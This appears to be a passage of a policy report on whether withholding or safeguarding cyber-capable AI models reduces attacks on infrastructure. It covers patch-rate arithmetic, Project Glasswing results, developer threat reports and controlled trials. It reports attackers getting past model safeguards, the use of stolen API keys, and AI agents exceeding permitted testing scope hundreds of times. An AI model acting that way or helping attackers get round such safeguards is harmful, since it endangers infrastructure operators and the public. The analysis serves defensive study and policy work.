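Anthropic began withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In the paper's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

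Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous. Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 at 160, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. An attacker who wanted a model as good as Mythos Preview, without a company monitoring its use, therefore had to wait five to seven months.

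Anthropic could not have produced that delay alone. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower. Attackers who could get around its safeguards, or buy access to it from a reseller, hardly had to wait. Withholding a model delays attackers only until they can use a good substitute, so a developer that does so relies on its competitors' safeguards as well as on the slower progress of open-weight models.

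### What a delay is worth

A delay has two benefits. The first is that attackers are less effective while it lasts. In the earlier invented example, an intruder committed 39.5 break-ins a month with the strongest model and 11.1 with a weaker one. Withholding the strongest model for six months would prevent about 170 break-ins, even if no organisation used the time to improve its security.

The second benefit depends on the defenders. AISI calls the lag preparation time, but the value of that time depends on how quickly an organisation works. Suppose one operator fixes 10% of its remaining weaknesses each month and another fixes 2%. After *t* months the share fixed is

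1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

where *r* is the monthly rate.

| Length of the delay | Fixed at 10% a month | Fixed at 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 19% | 4% |
| 4 months | 34% | 8% |
| 6 months | 47% | 11% |
| 12 months | 72% | 22% |

The slow operator would need nearly three years to fix half its weaknesses. Extending a restriction from six months to twelve would give it time to fix only 22% of them, and everyone else would have requests blocked for another six months. Speeding up the slow operator's fixes would achieve more than a longer delay.

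Suppose the chance of each route working falls in proportion to the share of weaknesses fixed. When the intruder gets the strongest model, organisations like the fast operator would suffer about 23 break-ins a month instead of 39.5. Organisations like the slow operator would suffer about 36, so six months of preparation would have reduced their break-ins by only 9%.

This is too optimistic for the slow operator, because researchers keep finding new weaknesses. If both operators begin with 100 weaknesses and learn of three more each month, after six months the fast one has 67 left and the slow one has 106, more than it started with despite working throughout the delay.

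AI is speeding up the discovery of new weaknesses. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports Richard Horne's statement that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that one widely used open-source project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) had told organisations to prepare for this. Each fix helps owners who can install it promptly but adds to the backlog of those who cannot.

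### Why the slower rate fits operational technology

For operational technology (OT), the 2% rate is probably nearer the truth. The evidence is indirect, but nearly all of it points that way.

Some weaknesses disappear only when the owner replaces the device. OT usually lasts 10 to 15 years, so an owner who replaces it at an even pace replaces only 3% to 5% of it in six months, compared with 10% to 17% for office equipment.

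Other weaknesses have patches that must wait for an outage. Plants tend to install many patches during a planned outage and almost none in between, so a steady monthly rate describes their patching poorly. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a six-month delay has an even chance of including that stop. The same delay could therefore help one plant a great deal and an identical one hardly at all. Warning operators of a restriction's likely end date would let some of them bring an outage forward.

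The NCSC's annual report describes similar problems across all kinds of organisation. Martin writes that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that owners could already have patched, and that Horne criticised organisations for using systems that their makers no longer supported. Office IT is easier to patch than OT, so owners who neglect it are unlikely to patch OT quickly. But the NCSC was describing organisations that attackers had got into, and those are probably slower to patch than average.

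Slow patching has become more dangerous because AI can turn a patch into an attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for six releases of a widely used program into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. That program's users normally get an update soon after the fix appears. A plant that waits for an outage to install updates gives attackers far longer to do the same thing, if the plant's software maker publishes enough detail.

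So a programme that finds and fixes many flaws can make slow operators less safe for a while, because each published fix reveals to attackers a weakness that those operators have not yet patched.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to use the delay to let defenders find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the project began with about 50 partners and added about 150 organisations from June. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

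HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* gives results for individual partners. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model found in a comparable scan of an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws.

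These counts are of flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until its owner fixes it. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that "almost none of them has been patched" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which Epoch AI has also doubted.

Anthropic withheld findings partly because it was following the software industry's convention of disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. When Schneier wrote, the project was about two months old, so few of its findings were due for disclosure.

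That explanation was weaker after five months, when VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public record. Anthropic claimed that software maintainers had fixed 421 of its findings, but VulnCheck could not reproduce that number from the entries. One part of the record listed 70 flaws with standard public identification numbers, while another listed 82. VulnCheck suspected careless record-keeping and still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

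If the 421 fixes came from the 6,202 flagged flaws, maintainers had fixed about 7%, closer to the slow operator's rate than to the fast one's. The true share could be higher, because some flagged flaws were presumably false alarms or duplicates, or lower if the scan had continued and flagged more. Either way, AI made the search much faster but didn't speed up repairs as much, and HotHardware describes sorting and fixing the flaws as the hard part.

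A water plant also gets only part of the head start, because others must first find the flaw and write a patch. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in April, the software maker takes the full 90 days to write a patch, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months. The plant then has about two months to install the patch. At the slow rate, it would fix 4% of its weaknesses in that time.

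Glasswing probably did more for infrastructure indirectly, by improving software that office networks and internet services use. Intruders often enter through those systems first, and the software's makers can update it quickly. The benefit is hard to measure because a flaw that attackers never used leaves no incident to record.

### What operators can do in six months

An operator that cannot patch its equipment in time can still make it harder to reach. In its alert on agentic offensive frameworks, CISA advises organisations to remove systems from the internet where they can and protect the rest in other ways. If an owner cannot patch a system soon, CISA suggests taking it out of use or adding a separate protection, such as a barrier that blocks the risky connection. The NCSC and Dragos, the firm that studied the Monterrey intrusion, give similar advice.

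| Measure | How it helps | Does the plant usually have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Take control screens off the public internet | An intruder can no longer reach them directly | No |
| Require a phishing-resistant login for remote access | A stolen password is no longer enough | No |
| Separate the office network from OT | A break-in at the office stays there | Sometimes, briefly |
| Approve and rehearse emergency disconnection | Staff can shut an intruder out without waiting for permission | No, apart from tests |
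| Patch or replace the control equipment | The weakness itself disappears | Usually |

The answers in the last column are typical but will not hold for every plant. Based on them, a small utility could begin with the measures that need no outage and leave patching until the next planned outage.

Reducing exposure works faster than repair because one change can protect many devices. Suppose an operator has 100 weaknesses and an outsider can reach 40 of them only through one remote connection. Closing that connection puts those 40 out of the outsider's reach in a day. Fixing 40 weaknesses at a rate of 2% of the remainder each month would take more than two years. The weaknesses still exist after the connection is closed, and an intruder who gets in another way can use them, but far fewer people could try.

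Some connections have to stay open, for example so that a supplier can maintain the equipment, and a stronger login matters most for these. CISA recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and removing older login methods that do not support it. It also advises giving each account only the permissions it needs, so that an intruder who steals a supplier's login can reach one machine instead of the whole plant. These measures apply to the connection leading to the equipment, so they can work even for a controller too old to have a password.

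Separating the networks takes more planning because operators first have to find every connection, including those set up for temporary jobs and then forgotten. The work is urgent because an AI agent can search for the same connections without stopping. According to Martin, the NCSC warns that a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Operators can use the same kind of tool to search first, if the developer's safeguards allow it.

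Faster containment means cutting an intruder off before the intrusion spreads. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours in several attacks. A utility whose technician must reach a manager before disconnecting anything could easily lose that much time on a Sunday. CISA advises organisations to decide who may act, and to approve and test the actions, before an incident. In a plant, the test should include running the process by hand, because staff will hesitate to disconnect a network if they do not know whether the pumps will keep working.

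Staff also have to notice the intrusion. CISA recommends collecting records in one protected place and watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that stop working. Lists of addresses that attackers have used are less dependable. The Hacker News reports that ARTEX agents replace blocked addresses within minutes, and that defences built around one framework miss the others. Monitoring behaviour should keep working as the frameworks change, at least while they remain as noisy as the NCSC says they are.

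The smallest operators may need help with even the quick measures. Martin reports that the British government plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure, and £60 million on the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. An earlier trial on government systems found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. If the new centre, like Glasswing, finds more problems than owners can fix, its value to a small water company will depend on whether it sends someone to help with the repairs.

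The NCSC believes defenders keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them, but only if they invest in using it. A government that restricts a model could therefore set a date by which operators must take control systems off the internet and secure their remote logins, and pay for the work where a utility has only one technician. Those changes would still protect the plant after an open-weight model had caught up with the restricted one.

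## Testing whether restrictions have reduced attacks

A restriction has reduced attacks if they are fewer or less harmful than they would have been without it. As with uplift, investigators can only estimate what would have happened otherwise. A rise or fall in attacks does not prove that a restriction failed or worked, because attacks might have risen faster without it or fallen anyway.

Developers often publish the number of requests they block or the share of test requests their models refuse. Neither figure shows whether attackers give up or switch to another tool after a refusal, and one attacker who tries 20 times can add 20 to the count of blocked requests.

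Another problem is that refusal scores depend on how the tester sets up the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that in tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. Booz Allen concluded that how well safeguards work depends on context and configuration.

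### Developers' threat reports

AI developers regularly describe malicious users they have caught and banned. The best-known example, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

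Good defences, rather than the bans, may have protected some of the other 25 or so organisations. Claude also hindered the group by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The bans may have come too late for the organisations the group did break into, because Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to other teams.

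Anthropic does not say what the group did next. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so after closing the accounts it would have lost sight of the operators unless they came back. Every threat report has this problem, because a developer knows much less about attackers once it has banned them.

Even a large set of bans does not show whether restrictions have reduced attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six. It says the increase is consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

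The same increase could occur if safeguards were driving amateurs away. Suppose that, of every 100 users in the first period, 67 are low-risk and 33 are riskier. If 41 of the low-risk users give up and all the riskier ones stay, the riskier share rises to 33 of 59, or 56%. The 832 accounts also include only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so a change in what Anthropic can detect or document would change the percentages too.

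Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harm.

That is the most favourable evidence in the report for a strict restriction, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period, and Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases rather than a representative sample. Attackers could also do what they wanted with the company's less restricted models, so Fable's safeguards may have moved them to Opus without preventing any attacks.

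The report also gives some evidence of how attackers keep their access to AI. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole keys to AI models during their intrusions, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning criminals' own accounts does little if they can use stolen keys. At an energy company, the intruders claimed they could control how electric cars charged in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, and nobody can tell whether they would have used any such control if left alone.

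Banned users can also have many replacement accounts. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They were not attacking infrastructure, but the number suggests that banning one account may do little to stop a well-funded organisation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI blocked new registrations as well as banning existing accounts when it acted against a Cambodian scam network in August 2026, so it evidently expects some banned users to return.

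OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, concerns Russian and Iranian propaganda rather than intrusions, so it provides little evidence about attacks on infrastructure. It does illustrate how much of an operation can survive a ban. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America, and local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for wrote much of what it published. Closing the ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped those employees from writing.

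### The rise in incidents in autumn 2026

Incident counts have the advantage of including attackers no AI company has caught. They rose sharply in autumn 2026, while the main developers had safeguards in place. Greig reports that companies that help victims of cyberattacks had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier.

Suppose one such company dealt with 100 breaches last year and 150 this year. Those counts alone can't show whether the restrictions reduced breaches, because that depends on how many there would have been this year without them. If there would have been 200, the restrictions prevented 50. If there would have been 150, they prevented none. If there would have been 140, they caused 10, perhaps by slowing defenders down.

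The missing number is especially hard to estimate for that autumn because so much changed at once. Attackers had new agentic offensive frameworks, including ARTEX, and better and cheaper open-weight models to run them. Anthropic relaxed some of Fable's restrictions in September. The response companies' figures also cover all breaches, including those in which the attacker did not use AI.

Official data cannot yet show whether restrictions have reduced attacks. The Hacker News points out that CISA's alert on these frameworks does not separate attempts from break-ins. If a restriction halved successful attacks while attempts doubled, CISA's total could therefore rise.

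Counts also give equal weight to very different outcomes. The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the attack on Monterrey's water utility because the intruders stole data, although they failed to reach the operational technology (OT), according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*. An attack that stopped the pumps would also count as one incident. If restrictions made attacks less harmful but not rarer, a count could not show it.

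### Controlled studies of people using AI

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems, and AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes this randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted three chains of hacking exercises, each representing an attack from beginning to end. Only half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

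The differences in whole-chain completion rates with and without AI were generally too small to rule out chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and five among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

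A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a large effect. Suppose a trial had 40 novices in each group, and 38% of those with AI finished the easiest chain compared with 20% of those without. The difference would be 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 38, so the tool might have had no effect or might have nearly tripled the number of novices who succeeded.

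The trial also provides rare evidence of how refusals affect people attempting an attack. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals therefore noticeably slowed about one in five AI users. But participants who were refused may have made different requests from those who were not, so comparing the two groups' success would not isolate the effect of refusals.

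AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because this early help seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to keep going. If real attackers behave the same way, a refusal at the start may stop a beginner who would have managed the later steps.

The results went out of date quickly. The same RAND team gave the exercises to AI agents available to the public in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that showed no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in mainly when a program got stuck.

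This was a test of agents, not a second randomised trial. One agent benefited from progress another had left on the target, and nobody was defending the systems. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that novices gain little from current models. Any safeguards in those products did not stop the agents from finishing, though a developer may reasonably allow exercises that students use for training.

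In *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured how an AI agent affected people who already do penetration testing. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair the agent. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical network and permission to attack only certain parts of it.

| Result | With an AI agent | Without AI |
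|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who went outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Actions outside the permitted area | 505 | 8 |

The AI user had more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, although someone working without AI had the best individual score. The agent working alone found many weaknesses at the edge of the network but none inside it. People and the agent got further together than either usually did alone.

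The figures on straying outside the permitted area are relevant to reckless misuse because none of the participants was trying to cause damage. Four participants accounted for 87% of the 505 actions outside the area, but when Yu and colleagues excluded those four and their partners, 11 of the 16 remaining AI users had still strayed, compared with two of the 16 others. In a plant, a system just outside the permitted area could control the pumps.

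In the accompanying survey, 43% of people who gave an AI tool a goal and let it work reported such problems, compared with 6% of people who used it for small pieces of help. This supports restricting what agents may do by themselves, as Linder and colleagues proposed, even where a model is free to give advice.

Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it could do authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. Their results therefore show what a tool with few refusals can add, and that a research team had no difficulty finding one.

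### What a trial of safeguards would need

Aguirre and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, compared people who had AI with people who had none. To test a restriction, researchers also need to compare the same model with its safeguards on and off. They should let one group switch to other tools, because real attackers can. The completion rates in this table are invented.

| Group | Complete the attack |
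|---|---|
| No AI | 10% |
| Model with safeguards, no other AI allowed | 20% |
| Model with safeguards, any other tool allowed | 45% |
| Model without safeguards | 50% |

Without the third group, the safeguards would appear to remove 30 of the 40 points of uplift, but they remove only five once people can switch tools. For an 80% chance of detecting the five-point effect, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each of the two groups they compare, versus about 36 for the 30-point effect. An affordable trial could therefore easily measure how well the safeguards work on the restricted tool but fail to detect whether they still reduce uplift when people can switch.

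*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published in February 2026, is a good model for other parts of the design. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a set of laboratory tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the whole workflow. This result is not evidence about cyberattacks, but it suggests that a cyber trial should avoid tasks that nearly everyone fails, because they reveal little about the tool.

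Even a perfect trial would measure what people can do, but not whether they would keep trying after an AI tool refused to help. Volunteers have agreed to spend the day on the task and do not risk prosecution, whereas a bored teenager looking at a water company's control screen may give up after a refusal. Measuring deterrence requires data on people who chose for themselves whether to continue.

### The Fable 5 suspension as a natural experiment

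The suspension of Fable 5 may offer a chance to collect such data. The model became unavailable to everyone on a known date and returned 19 days later, for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks at the time. If it had been helping attackers, attacks should have fallen during the suspension and risen again afterward.

A researcher would need at least the following:

- the date each attack began, since victims may discover it weeks later
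- the AI tools the attacker used before, during and after the suspension
- attempts and successful break-ins as separate totals
- how quickly defenders who had relied on Fable fixed flaws and responded to intrusions
- a comparison group of attacks that the suspension could not have affected, such as those carried out without AI

Researchers need a comparison group because attacks vary from week to week for many reasons. They could have compared attacks from different countries if Anthropic had been able to suspend only foreign users, as the government's order required, but the shutdown was worldwide.

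The suspension's effect may also have been too small to detect. Suppose investigators normally record 100 AI-assisted attacks in 19 days. Chance alone could easily make the number of attacks in two such periods differ by 28. If attackers used Fable in 2% of cases, the suspension could have prevented two attacks at most, and no statistical method would detect that reduction. The true share may have been even lower, because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic later reported no malicious cyber activity on it.

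A study that found no effect on attacks would provide almost no evidence about restrictions in general. It might provide more evidence of how losing Fable hindered defenders, since people who used it for legitimate work could describe what they did without it. Fable's return is also a poor test, because Anthropic had added a stricter classifier by then.

Developers could run better natural experiments themselves. A classifier that blocks requests scoring above a threshold treats two nearly identical users differently if their requests score just above and just below it. Comparing what the two groups do over the following weeks would show how much the block changed their behavior, without unblocking dangerous requests for research. But most users near the threshold are harmless, and the developer would need information from outside its service to learn whether any of them attacked someone.

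### Deterrence or displacement

People who believe that restrictions work can point out that incident reports omit people whom the restrictions deter, such as someone who gives up after a chatbot refuses to explain how to get into a control system. The investigated attacks come from people who were not deterred, so those attacks alone can't show how many others the restrictions prevented.

RAND's finding about onboarding supports this view, because it suggests that beginners depend most on help when a refusal is most likely to put them off. The growing share of riskier users among Anthropic's banned accounts would also be expected if beginners were leaving. Even the rise in autumn 2026 fits this view, because it began around when a strong open-weight model, GLM-5.3, became available. The rise may therefore show how many attacks the restrictions on closed models had been preventing.

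Sceptics reply that attackers have found other ways to use AI. In Anthropic's September cases, criminals, spies and a lone hacktivist all kept using it, some of them through stolen keys, and software for running whole attacks is free to download. The NCSC says cheap open models and illegal resellers have made attacks less expensive. If an agent that costs under $20 can finish exercises that most novices failed a year earlier, amateurs no longer need much persistence to find a substitute. On this view, the autumn rise reflects attackers' use of alternatives that restrictions had led them to look for.

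Sceptics also fairly object that if a fall in attacks shows that restrictions work, and a rise shows that they prevented something worse, no result could count against them. People who believe restrictions deter attacks therefore have to say in advance what change in attacks they expect.

| Observation | Expected if restrictions deter people | Expected if attackers only switch |
|---|---|---|
| What refused users do next | Most stop asking for that kind of help | Most ask another model or open a new account |
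| Tools found in attacks after a restriction tightens | Less use of the restricted model, with little to replace it | Other models replace it almost one for one |
| Clumsy attempts on decoy control screens | They fall when a restriction tightens | They stay about the same |
| Who attacks after a strong open-weight model appears | Many newcomers with little skill | Mostly attackers who were already active |

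Decoys are especially useful because they record attempts that would never become incidents. A decoy that imitates a small water plant's control screen attracts careless beginners, the people restrictions are most likely to deter. Researchers would need to run many decoys before and after a change in restrictions, and compare clumsy visits with skilled ones. Decoys would still miss people who give up before touching any target, but if restrictions deter many beginners, fewer should reach the decoys.

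It can be hard to tell which model an attacker used. Otto reports that Anthropic alleges two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. An attacker who appeared to switch from Claude to one of these services might still have been using Claude, and a new restriction on Claude could have affected him without him knowing why.

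If a developer reports that restrictions deterred many attackers and an incident responder reports no noticeable difference in attacks, both could be right. Suppose AI tools refuse to help 60 amateurs, who would each succeed 2% of the time, and 40 professionals, who would each succeed 30% of the time. Half of the amateurs give up, while all the professionals switch to equally good tools. The number of attackers falls by 30%, but the expected number of successful attacks falls by less than 5%, from 13.2 to 12.6.

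The harm prevented could still be substantial. If each successful attack by a reckless amateur did ten times as much harm as one by a professional, for example because the amateur changed settings he did not understand, the same restriction would prevent 25% of the total harm. Studies therefore need to record each attacker's skill and the damage done, as well as the number of attacks.

AI developers currently know whom they refused, and threat investigators know who attacked, but neither can easily match the two. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and investigators build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse with malicious cyber activity. To test restrictions, the database would have to include refused requests as well as successful misuse. It would also need enough privacy protection that a penetration tester who triggered a classifier would not be listed as a suspect.
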